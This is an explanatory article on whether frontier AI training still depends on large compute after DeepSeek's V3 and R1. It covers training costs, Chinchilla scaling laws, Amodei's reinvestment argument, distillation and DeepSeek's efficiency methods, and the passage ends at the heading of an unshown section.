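# Does large-scale compute still matter for training frontier AI models after DeepSeek?

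## What DeepSeek released and the question it raised

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text through enormous numbers of additions and multiplications. These are called floating-point operations, or FLOP, and the number used to train a model is its training compute. In the early 2020s the leading American AI companies trained each generation of models with far more compute than the last, and investors valued chipmakers on the expectation that this would continue. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, China, released a model that came close to the best American ones, with a reported training budget of a few million dollars. People have argued since then about whether training frontier models still requires huge amounts of compute.

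### Two models and a stock-market fall

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used AI in its trading. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that the fund invested in 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 processors in 2021 and spun DeepSeek off in May 2023. In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose model, along with the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), an unusually detailed account of how it built the model. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The programmer Simon Willison called the training cost "by far the most interesting detail". DeepSeek used 2.788 million GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for one hour) to train V3, while Meta used 30.84 million, eleven times as many, to train Llama 3.1 405B on a similar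 amount of text.

R1 followed on 20 January 2025. It is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. OpenAI had announced the first prominent reasoning model, o1, only the previous September. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI progress, counted eleven benchmarks on which DeepSeek quoted scores for both models, and o1 led on six. DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million output tokens (words or fragments of words) for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. Epoch AI attributed most of that gap to OpenAI's profit margin rather than to a more efficient model, but it was easy to assume that R1's cost was also 27 times lower.

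The markets reacted a week later, on Monday 27 January. Nvidia's shares closed down 16.86 percent, erasing $589 billion of market value, more than any company had ever lost in a day, as Investing.com reported in *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025). The Nasdaq fell more than 3 percent, according to Fortune (2025), and Broadcom and TSMC each fell by at least 10 percent. NBC DFW reported losses of at least 8.7 percent for the server makers Dell and Super Micro and for Oracle, a main investor in Stargate, a $500 billion project that had just been announced.

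Patel and colleagues rejected what they described as the new consensus, that DeepSeek was so efficient "that we don't need more compute". That belief persisted into September 2025, when DeepSeek reported that training R1 had cost $294,000. ITPro's *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water* compared that figure with a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that building one model could eventually cost $100 billion, and concluded that the forecast looked refuted. Whether that conclusion is right depends on what the $294,000 covered.

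### How training turns compute into a model

A language model consists of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the first stage of training, pretraining, the model predicts each next token in a very large body of text. The training software compares each prediction with the real token and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. A loss of 2, for instance, means the geometric average of the probabilities the model gave to the correct next tokens was about 13.5 percent.

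The cost of this is easy to estimate. For every token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP, while the model makes its prediction. Working out the corrections takes about twice as much again. That makes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and hence the usual rule

C ≈ 6ND

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, compared the rule with an itemised count for six models and found the two within about 10 percent of each other.

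The same researchers, at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a single formula to the losses. It is the best-known scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss. E is the part that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is a penalty for having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β a penalty for having seen a limited amount of text. The constants A, B, α and β come from the experiments. DeepMind's first published values were off, partly through rounding and partly because the fitting software stopped too early, as Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, discovered when they tried to reproduce them. Their corrected version is

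L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For example, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a size penalty of 0.050, a data penalty of 0.132 and a predicted loss of 2.00. Chinchilla used about the same compute, but had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its size penalty is 0.082, its data penalty is 0.075, and its predicted loss is lower, at 1.97. Chinchilla also outperformed Gopher in DeepMind's tests.

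As the training budget grows, the best split increases N and D at nearly the same rate, because α and β are nearly equal; *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) sets out the derivation. The resulting ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio only minimises the loss for a given training budget. A company that expects many users may prefer a smaller model trained for much longer, since it costs less to run.

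If Chinchilla had ten times the compute, divided evenly between size and data, the two penalties together would fall from 0.157 to 0.104. Another factor of ten would bring them to 0.069. Each tenfold increase removes about a third of what is left, so the gains shrink but do not stop. These numbers show the shape of the curve and should not be treated as forecasts. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula predicts the losses of much larger runs poorly, and that the error grows with the gap in compute. Loss is also not the same as skill at mathematics or programming.

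A lab can lower the loss in this formula by raising N and D, which takes compute. Better methods or data improve efficiency by changing the constants, so the same loss takes less compute. A lab with better constants still gets a lower loss from a larger compute budget.

### The arithmetic for V3

V3 is a mixture of experts, a network in which each token passes through only a small part of the whole. It has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and the active ones are those that count towards compute. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so

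6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is about 400 tokens per active parameter, twenty times the Chinchilla ratio. That ratio does not apply directly here, because DeepMind derived it from models that use all their parameters on every token.

DeepSeek ran the training on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. Pretraining took 2.664 million GPU-hours, or a little under two months on the whole cluster. Each trillion tokens took 180,000 GPU-hours, or 3.7 days. Two short later stages brought the total to 2.788 million GPU-hours, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

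DeepSeek's reported pretraining hours are plausible for the hardware, although many people suspected that the real cost was higher. Dividing 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by those hours gives about 340 trillion operations per second per chip, an ordinary rate equal to 23 percent of the peak speed that Epoch AI assumed for an H800. If DeepSeek had understated the hours, the calculated rate would have been implausibly high. Epoch AI concluded that the reported costs were "if anything high" for a model of this design and found no sign of underreporting.

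### What R1 added

DeepSeek made R1 from V3 by reinforcement learning (RL), the later stage of training in which a model tries tasks and the training software adjusts it according to how well it scored. The company's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the procedure most plainly for R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, mostly in mathematics, programming and logic. Simple rules then scored them: does the final number match, does the program pass its tests? Each answer's score counted relative to its group:

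advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1 point, and the other 12 earn nothing. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes answers like the right ones more likely and answers like the wrong ones less likely. Over 10,400 steps, with 32 questions in each, R1-Zero's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. R1 went through further rounds of RL and of fine-tuning on selected examples, partly to make its reasoning readable.

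If all 16 answers are wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from comparing them. The method therefore needs a starting model that already succeeds some of the time. For this reason, Epoch AI considered building a strong, cheap base model to be most of the difficulty in making R1, and DeepSeek also credited the potential already in the pretrained model.

This second stage was cheap. In January 2025 Epoch AI estimated its cost at about $1 million, though it had to guess how many answers DeepSeek sampled at each step. Patel and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek had left the figure out of its paper because it would reveal a larger stock of chips. DeepSeek published its first figure for R1, $294,000, in the journal *Nature* that September, CTV News reported. By that accounting, the main work took under twelve days on 512 chips, and both outside guesses were too high.

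| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer inputs | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero: reinforcement learning | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: creation of fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Together | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

The $294,000 that ITPro compared with a $100 billion forecast covered only the last twentieth of the training. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* pointed out at the time that the figure excluded the much larger cost of V3.

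DeepSeek also used distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs or output probabilities. Quanta Magazine's *How Distillation Makes AI Models Smaller and Cheaper* traces the technique to a 2015 Google paper. DeepSeek used an R1-series model as a teacher in V3's post-training, and used R1 as the teacher for several smaller models.

### What the totals leave out

DeepSeek stated in its report that the $5.576 million covers only the official training of V3 and excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". An ablation is a trial run with one component changed or removed to find out what it contributes. The figure for R1 also leaves out DeepSeek's earlier trials of its methods on a model of 30 billion parameters. The $2 rent is notional too. DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres, so the figure is a price for using chips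 that somebody had already bought.

PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reported that Bank of America called the number "misleading" on these grounds. In *Written Testimony* to a committee of the US House of Representatives, the policy analyst Gregory Allen objected that the number leaves out hundreds of earlier experiments and so should not be compared with American firms' total spending. He also said it omits post-training, although the V3 total includes a small amount for it. The objection is sound, but it applies to comparisons of one run with a company's whole budget. The elevenfold difference in Willison's comparison with Llama 3.1 still holds because he compares one training run with another.

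Only outside estimates of DeepSeek's total spending are available. Patel and colleagues believed that it had access to about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, which include the H100, the H800 and the less powerful H20, and that it shared them with High-Flyer. They roughly estimated the total investment in servers at $1.6 billion, the cost of operating them at $944 million, and GPU spending over the company's history at more than $500 million. OODA Loop's summary of the same analysis gave the server investment as $1.3 billion. Dario Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* valued 50,000 such chips at around $1 billion, but warned that he could not be sure the report of them was true.

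As a rough estimate, 50,000 chips running all year would supply 438 million GPU-hours. Training V3 and R1 took less than 3 million, or under one percent. Even if the estimate is five times too high, the two models account for only a few percent of a year's capacity. The share of the remaining capacity that went into research is unknown, because some of it was used for trading and serving users, and many of the chips were poorly suited to training.

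### Three questions in one

The debate in January 2025 combined three separate questions, and answering yes to one does not require answering yes to the others.

V3 is good evidence that a given capability needs less compute than it used to. The comparison with Llama 3.1 405B supports this, as does one with Llama 3 70B, which took about twice V3's compute by Epoch AI's estimate and did markedly worse on benchmarks. Epoch AI attributed the difference to better algorithms and possibly better data. How fast such savings arrive, and whether DeepSeek's were unusual, is still an open question. Amodei replied within days that V3 was roughly in line with the existing trend.

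Whether reaching a new capability first still takes the most compute is a separate question. DeepSeek's releases tell us much less about it, because DeepSeek was not first. V3 matched GPT-4o seven months after OpenAI released it, and R1 came four months after OpenAI announced o1. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP and gives what it calls a speculative guess of 4 × 10^25 for o1. If that guess is right, DeepSeek matched o1 with a tenth of the compute OpenAI had used. OpenAI might also have managed with a tenth, had it known how. Equally, a lab with DeepSeek's methods and ten times its compute might have gone well past both models.

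The answer also depends on whether one counts the compute for a single training run or for a whole lab. Epoch AI found in 2026 that most of what AI labs spend on compute goes to experiments. A lab can make each final run cheaper and still need more chips every year, because it tests more ideas, trains larger models or serves more people. Nvidia sells chips for all of these purposes, so the $5.576 million figure that alarmed its shareholders is a poor guide by itself to how many chips its customers will want. By 31 January, four days after the sell-off, Patel and colleagues had reported that demand for DeepSeek's models had begun to push up prices for Nvidia's H100 and H200.

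## The case that scale remains decisive

People who think scale still decides which lab leads make two arguments. The first is that labs use efficiency gains to train stronger models, so the lab with the most compute stays ahead. The second is that today's cheap models are good because they learned from expensive ones, which labs had to train first.

### Spending the savings again

Amodei gave the best-known version of the reinvestment argument in a January 2025 essay. He starts from scaling laws, under which more training compute gives steadily better results, all else equal. He illustrates this with invented figures, in which a $1 million model might solve 20 percent of a set of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent and a $100 million model 60 percent.

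Innovations shift this curve. Amodei measures each one by its compute multiplier, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for the same result. With a multiplier of 2, a lab gets the 40 percent model for $5 million. He writes that every frontier company regularly finds multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes finds one of 2 and very occasionally one of 10. Small gains compound, so eight improvements of 1.2 multiply to 4.3. In 2020 his team estimated the yearly gain from algorithms at 1.68x. By 2025 he guessed about 4x, but that figure seems to include better hardware as well as better algorithms, and so measures the overall fall in cost.

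Amodei expects these efficiency gains to lead labs to spend more, not less, because a more intelligent system is worth so much. He writes that the savings are "poured back into making even smarter models for the same huge cost".

He uses invented scores to show how this affects competition. If a smaller lab spends $10 million on each model, a larger lab spends $100 million, and costs fall 4x a year for both, then costs fall tenfold in about 20 months.

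| Time | Gain since the start | Smaller lab's score | Larger lab's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1x | 40% | 60% |
| 12 months | 4x | 52% | 72% |
| 20 months | 10x | 60% | 80% |
| 40 months | 100x | 80% | 100% |
| 60 months | 1,000x | 100% | 100% |

After 20 months the smaller lab reaches the larger lab's original score, but the larger lab has improved by the same amount. A multiplier that both labs can use doesn't change the ratio between their effective budgets, because 4 × $100 million is still ten times 4 × $10 million.

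The argument that scale remains decisive is older than DeepSeek's models. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of greater efficiency. Through the access effect, more developers can afford a given level of performance. Through the performance effect, each developer gets more performance for the same money. Developers with small and large budgets both benefit, so those with large budgets tend to reach new capabilities first. The gap can also widen if the leader's budget grows faster. The paper cites estimates of $4.6 million for training GPT-3 in 2020 and up to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023.

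An efficiency gain leaves the relative gap in effective compute between two labs unchanged only if both get the same multiplier. A small lab that found a tenfold improvement and kept it secret would offset a tenfold compute disadvantage. But DeepSeek published its main methods, so richer labs could adopt them. Some improvements also help large runs more than small ones. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes the most effective innovations in DeepSeek-V3 as ones that "work best at scale". If such a method were worth 4x to the smaller lab and 6x to the larger one, a tenfold gap between them would grow to fifteenfold.

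### Would labs really spend more?

After R1's release, Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella and others supported the reinvestment argument with the Jevons paradox, the observation that using a resource more efficiently can increase total consumption of it. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* reaches a similar conclusion but argues that the analogy is weak, because greater efficiency usually reduces total use in modern energy markets and no economic law requires AI to behave differently.

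Whether a fall in the price of AI raises spending on it depends on how readily AI can replace other things that companies buy, above all human labour. If it replaces them easily, companies shift more of their budgets to AI as its price falls; otherwise, they keep the savings. Epoch AI notes that during the deep-learning era, the compute needed for a given pretraining performance fell about threefold a year, while spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold. Greater efficiency therefore does not always reduce spending, though these figures do not show that it caused the increase.

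The history of ordinary computing suggests that the trend may not continue forever. Spending on computing equipment grew to about 1 percent of US GDP by 2000, even as computation became vastly cheaper. It then fell as a share of the economy, perhaps because most buyers already had what they needed. The same could happen to AI if it stalled at the level of a good chatbot. Once everyone had one, a method that halved the compute required would mostly halve spending. Epoch AI expects spending to rise because it expects AI to take over much more human work. Wages make up about 60 percent of US GDP and computing hardware about 0.6 percent, so spending has a lot of room to grow. This part of the argument therefore depends on a forecast of what stronger models will be able to do.

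### Was V3 on trend?

Amodei used his 4x estimate to argue that V3 was an expected step. The calculation goes as follows.

1. Costs fall about 4x a year, so a model as good as the American models trained about a year earlier should cost 3 to 4 times less.
2. V3 is somewhat worse than those models. Amodei puts the difference at a factor of 2 on the scaling curve: a lab could have built something as weak as V3 for half the money.
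3. Multiplying 4 by 2 gives 8, so a V3 that cost 8 times less than the American models would be "totally normal".

DeepSeek put V3's training cost at $5.576 million. For V3 to match the trend's predicted eightfold saving, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have to have cost about $45 million. Amodei disclosed only that it cost "a few $10M's". If the true figure was $30 million, V3 was 5.4 times cheaper, a smaller saving than the trend would predict. Amodei therefore concluded that DeepSeek was on trend at best.

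His timing is a little generous, since elsewhere in the essay he puts DeepSeek 7 to 10 months behind. At 4x a year, costs would fall by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2 in that time. Including the factor of 2 for quality, V3 should be 4.5 to 6.3 times cheaper than Sonnet. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 would still be about on trend.

The factor of 2 is harder to defend. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, objected in *Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face on Dario's "On DeepSeek and Export Controls"* that it rested mostly on Anthropic's unpublished evaluations. He also disliked the comparison of DeepSeek's published cost with a vague figure. Without the factor of 2, and assuming Sonnet cost $30 million, DeepSeek made about 15 months of progress in 7 to 12 months, which is faster than the trend but hardly a break with it.

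The choice of comparison matters even more, because V3 looks exceptional next to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B but fairly ordinary next to Amodei's account of Claude. V3 took about a tenth of the compute of Llama, which was released five months earlier. If efficiency improves 4x a year, five months should reduce the compute needed by less than 2x. Either DeepSeek was far ahead of that trend or Meta was behind it. Meta's lag explains at least part of the gap, because Meta had chosen a design that uses every parameter on every token, although mixture-of-experts designs already existed.

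Amodei also had an interest in the outcome. He runs a competitor of DeepSeek, and he wrote the essay to defend American export controls on chips, which would be less useful if chips mattered less. *Anthropic CEO* (2025), a critique published on Hugging Face, added that Anthropic had a reason to play down reasoning models because it had none at the time. It also objected that the Sonnet he praised for coding was newer than the version whose age he cited, though it accepted his main point about falling costs. His interest is a good reason to discount the claims that only Anthropic could check, namely Sonnet's cost and V3's inferiority, but his reinvestment argument doesn't depend on either.

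### The crossover point

Amodei's third process is a change in what labs scale up. From 2020 to 2023 they mainly scaled up pretraining, and in 2024 they began to scale up reinforcement learning as well. Amodei argued that R1 appeared at a "crossover point", when a powerful new method was still cheap enough for several companies to use well.

If each tenfold increase in spending brings a similar improvement, going from $0.1 million to $1 million costs an extra $0.9 million, while going from $100 million to $1 billion costs an extra $900 million. Any company with a strong pretrained model can pay for the early steps, but only a few can pay for the later ones. The $294,000 that DeepSeek eventually reported for R1 falls within the lower range that Amodei had used as his example.

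He predicted that this openness would "rapidly cease" as companies raised their RL budgets to hundreds of millions of dollars and beyond. This is one of the essay's more useful claims because evidence could prove it wrong. If labs with small budgets kept producing reasoning models close to the best ones after other companies' budgets had grown, either the prediction would be wrong or the smaller labs would have found another way to keep up.

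One such way is to learn from somebody else's reasoning model. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* looked at two reasoning models with small RL stages, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning and Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron. Before RL, the developers had fine-tuned both models on worked examples, many of them written by other reasoning models. The small size of their RL stages is therefore weak evidence of what it took to create a model like o1 for the first time.

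### Does a lead in compute stay a lead in ability?

Falling costs show how quickly other labs can reach an existing capability, but they do not show that the largest training run must produce the best model. Scaling laws support that claim only when all else is equal, and labs differ in their methods, data and staff. In 2026 Epoch AI noted that the best models were not always those with the most training compute, and thought that xAI had probably used its compute inefficiently on Grok 3 and Grok 4. The defensible claim is that a lab with ten times the compute will usually produce the better model unless its rival is much more efficient. Epoch AI doubts that labs with less compute can keep such a lead in efficiency for long, because testing new methods also takes a lot of compute.

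Diminishing returns are a more serious problem for the argument. In the last row of the table above, both labs score 100 percent, so the larger lab's tenfold advantage no longer shows. Pilz and colleagues recognised this exception, citing software that reads handwritten digits. It passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, which left later, better-funded developers almost nothing to gain.

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that returns to compute diminish so strongly that models with limited budgets will approach the performance of the best ones, even if the leaders' compute grows exponentially faster. The Chinchilla scaling formula illustrates part of this. A model trained with ten times Chinchilla's compute would have a loss 0.053 lower than Chinchilla's. If training for both models became ten times more efficient, the difference would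 shrink to 0.035, although the ratio of their compute had not changed.

Whether this matters depends on what a small difference in loss is worth. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which extends the same framework, points out that benchmark accuracy has a ceiling, so models' scores must eventually converge. Other measures, such as the length of tasks a model can complete, have no ceiling. A slight edge can also be worth a lot in direct competition. Pilz and colleagues mention algorithmic trading, where a marginal speed advantage can capture most of the profit. The reinvestment argument is therefore strongest for open-ended work and weakest for tasks that a cheap model already does well enough.

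### Large models as teachers

The argument that capable small models depend on larger ones to teach them predates R1. In July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote that "the models have to first get larger before they can get smaller". He argued that pretraining forces models to memorise much of the internet, because examples of good thinking are mixed with facts of every kind. Only a large model can learn from this material and then rewrite it in a cleaner form, in his view. He described a process in which each model helps write the training data for the next, until a small model can become very capable by learning from a nearly perfect dataset. In this account, scale is essential partly as a step towards smaller models.

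Patel, Nishball and colleagues (2024) explained how this works in practice in *Scaling Laws*, another SemiAnalysis report. To create training data for programming, a lab has a model write many solutions to each task, tests them and keeps only those that pass. Where no test exists, another model judges the solutions, and the better it is, the fewer mistakes get through. A better model for writing solutions might solve a hard task once in 4 tries instead of once in 100, so it would need a twenty-fifth as many attempts for each usable example. Patel and colleagues thought many Chinese and open-source labs had caught up so fast largely because they had trained on text from GPT-4.

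Their most striking example is disputed. They reported that Anthropic had finished a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, and kept it private to improve the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet using the larger model's data and judgments. Amodei denied that any larger or more expensive model was involved in training 3.5 Sonnet. The report concerned the updated Sonnet of October 2024, while the training dates he gave fit the original, so the two statements may not contradict each other.

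That same December, Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, inferred from prices and speeds that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters, roughly an eighth as many as GPT-4. He thought OpenAI and Anthropic had probably distilled GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from larger models. But he also gave other reasons why models had shrunk, including longer training on more text and the need to serve many more users, so small size alone is weak evidence that a model was distilled from a larger, unreleased one.

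Reasoning models gave the argument a new form. Four days before R1's release, the pseudonymous essayist gwern (2025) argued that o1 and similar models were valuable less as products than as a way "to generate training data for the next model". When o1 reaches a right answer after many false starts, a lab can cut the dead ends and train the next model on what remains. The teacher model can therefore be useful even if it has no more parameters than the student, because it has spent more compute on each problem.

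The Algorithmic Bridge's *This Rumor About GPT-5 Changes Everything* took the idea furthest that month, suggesting that OpenAI had already built GPT-5 and was keeping it for internal use. Its author called this "pure speculation". The Algorithmic Bridge's later article *GPT-5* argued more modestly that large base models such as GPT-4.5 are more valuable to a lab for building other models than as products.

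Some of the best support for the case for scale comes from DeepSeek itself. Its researchers concluded in *DeepSeek-R1* that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond human intelligence "may still require more powerful base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning".

Put together, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Models trained with more compute make better teachers. Experiments that give the same student different teachers can test this.
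2. Better teachers provide better data and training signals, which make a student stronger than it would have become alone with the same compute. Comparing students trained with and without a teacher can test this.
3. Today's strong, cheap models owe much of their ability to such teachers. The evidence here is what labs disclose and how labs with less compute have kept up. The speed of algorithmic progress matters too, because better algorithms could explain cheap models without any teacher.
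4. Whoever trains a large teacher can recover the cost. This depends on how many students and users share it.
5. Therefore, cheap and strong models depend on somebody having trained a large one, and somebody will keep doing so.

The first three premises are enough for the first half of the conclusion. The fourth is necessary for the prediction about future spending, and commentators often leave it out.

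### A model without a teacher

R1-Zero looks like a counterexample because it learned to reason without worked examples from another reasoning model. A commenter on the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* found it strange that Amodei had not mentioned R1-Zero. A Chinese engineer whose reply to Amodei appears in Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible* argued that DeepSeek could have reached R1-Zero's level without access to OpenAI's data.

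R1-Zero acquired its reasoning abilities without a stronger teacher, which is a good reply to anyone who thinks DeepSeek merely copied o1. It does less to weaken the argument that small models need a large teacher, because that argument already requires some model to learn without a stronger one. R1-Zero also started from V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. When DeepSeek applied large-scale RL to a 32-billion-parameter model, the result was clearly worse than the same model distilled from R1.

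The engineer's point does show that the large teacher need not be American. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argued the opposite, that the rapid advances of DeepSeek and two other Chinese labs depend "in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". Anthropic concluded that export controls were working better than they appeared to. Anthropic is again an interested party, and whether those labs used Claude does not settle how much they gained from it.

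Even if every premise of the argument holds, the teacher model's owner may not stay ahead, because one large model can teach many students, including those of competitors. Anyone can download R1 and train on its answers, for example. Epoch AI classed distillation as a method that mostly widens access to existing performance and does little to raise the frontier. The two arguments for scale therefore partly conflict, since reinvestment keeps the richest lab in front while distillation lets poorer labs benefit from its spending. Epoch AI guessed in 2026 that distillation could shrink a tenfold compute disadvantage severalfold, but probably not remove it.

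## The case that efficiency has reduced the need for scale

Others conclude from the same models that better methods now provide much of the improvement that used to require larger training runs, and that a lab short of chips can make up for it with engineering. DeepSeek is their main example because it published enough detail to show what each of its methods saves. Some of these methods reduce the compute needed for training, while others save time or memory, which lowers the cost of running the same number of operations.

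### How DeepSeek built V3 cheaply

Most of the reduction in training compute comes from the mixture-of-experts design. In 58 of V3's 61 layers, DeepSeek replaced one large block of parameters with 257 smaller networks called experts. One expert processes every token. The layer scores the other 256 on how well they suit the token, uses only the eight with the highest scores, and adds up the results. V3 therefore uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, reports that training takes 250 billion operations per token. Llama 3.1 405B takes 2,448 billion, almost ten times as many.

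The design works well only if the experts receive similar numbers of tokens. When a few of them receive most of the tokens, the chips that hold them fall behind and the others sit idle. Developers usually prevent this by adding a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but too strong a penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adjusted the routing scores directly. After every training step, the software slightly lowers the scores of experts that received too many tokens and raises the scores of those that received too few. In a trial on a model of 229 billion parameters, this raised the result on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 70.7 to 74.5 percent. The result on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 68.3 to 67.2 percent.

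Moving tokens between experts on different machines also takes time, and for V3 the transfers would take about as long as the calculations. DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four machines. It also designed a schedule, DualPipe, that lets processors work on one batch of text while the data for another is in transit. With no overlap, training could have taken nearly twice as long.

DeepSeek did most of V3's matrix multiplications with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. In theory this doubles the speed of those multiplications, and each number takes half the memory. The number of operations stays the same, so the method reduces GPU-hours but not FLOP.

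An 8-bit number can take at most 256 values, so if one entry in a large table is unusually big, scaling the table to fit it rounds the small entries badly. DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small groups so that an outlier affected only its own group. DeepSeek also found that the H800 added up 8-bit products too coarsely, with errors of up to nearly 2 percent in one test, so it moved the running totals to 32-bit precision at short intervals. In trials on two smaller models, over about a trillion tokens, the loss stayed within 0.25 percent of the loss from 16-bit training.

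Multi-token prediction lets a model learn more from the same text. DeepSeek added a small module that also predicts the token after the next one, so every position in the text provides two training signals. In a trial on a 229-billion-parameter model, this raised the score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 44.5 to 53.7 percent. Other gains were small, and the score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by about a point. DeepSeek can discard the module after training or use it to draft tokens for the main model to check, which speeds up text generation.

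Multi-head latent attention mainly saves memory when the model is running. Attention is the mechanism that relates each token to the ones before it. To avoid repeating work, the software stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token. V3 has 128 attention heads in each layer, and each head uses 128 numbers for its key and 128 for its value. An ordinary design would therefore store 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. DeepSeek trained V3 to compress them into 512 numbers, from which it can rebuild the keys and values, plus 64 more that carry the token's position. With 61 layers and two bytes per number, the memory per token is

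(512 + 64) × 61 × 2 = 70,272 bytes

or about 70 KB. Llama 3.1 405B needs 516 KB, even though its heads already share keys and values. For a text of 100,000 tokens, that is 7 GB instead of 52 GB. The saving matters most for reasoning models, which write very long answers both for users and during RL.

The table compares V3 with Llama and with DeepSeek's previous model, V2. DeepSeek tested the base models itself, before fine-tuning, and reported the scores in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*.

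| | DeepSeek-V2 | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 236 billion | 405 billion | 671 billion |
| Parameters used per token | 21 billion | 405 billion | 37 billion |
| Operations per training token | 155 billion | 2,448 billion | 250 billion |
| Error in predicting text (bits per byte, lower is better) | 0.606 | 0.542 | 0.548 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 43.4% | 49.0% | 61.6% |
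| HumanEval (programming) | 43.3% | 54.9% | 65.2% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 51.4% | 52.8% | 64.4% |
| Natural Questions (factual recall) | 38.6% | 41.5% | 40.0% |

Llama still predicted general text slightly better than V3 and recalled slightly more facts on one test. V3 came close on both with about a tenth of the training compute, which is strong evidence that its design is efficient. V3's large lead in mathematics and programming is probably also due in good part to data, because DeepSeek had raised the share of mathematical and programming text in its corpus since V2.

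### Reinforcement learning with one model fewer

DeepSeek's RL method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), saves memory and computation in the later stage of training by doing without the value model that PPO, the older standard method, needs. A value model is a second network, usually about as large as the main one, that estimates how much reward to expect from each point in an answer. This is hard to estimate when the main model reasons at length, because the model may later correct a mistake in a half-finished answer.

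GRPO needs no value model, because it measures each answer's advantage against the other answers to the same question, as in the earlier example of R1-Zero's 16 answers. The rarer result counts more, whether it is a mistake on a question the model usually gets right or a success on one it usually gets wrong. Suppose the model writes four answers, and the three right ones earn 1 point each while the wrong one earns 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right answer an advantage of +0.58 and the wrong one an advantage of −1.73.

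The software then adjusts the model to increase the average, over the group, of

min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i) − β D

Here A_i is the advantage of answer i, and ρ_i is the probability of that answer under the adjusted model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. Making a right answer more likely raises ρ_i and therefore the total. The clip function limits ρ_i to a set range, so making a good answer even more likely beyond that range doesn't raise the total further. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for drifting.

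The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts GRPO's saving at one of three sets of model weights. But GRPO usually needs many more answers per question, because an answer's score is meaningful only relative to the rest of its group. It also does not clearly produce better models. When DeepSeek compared it with PPO on mathematics problems, using a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO at its usual settings did much worse than GRPO but came close after careful tuning.

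### R1-Zero as evidence

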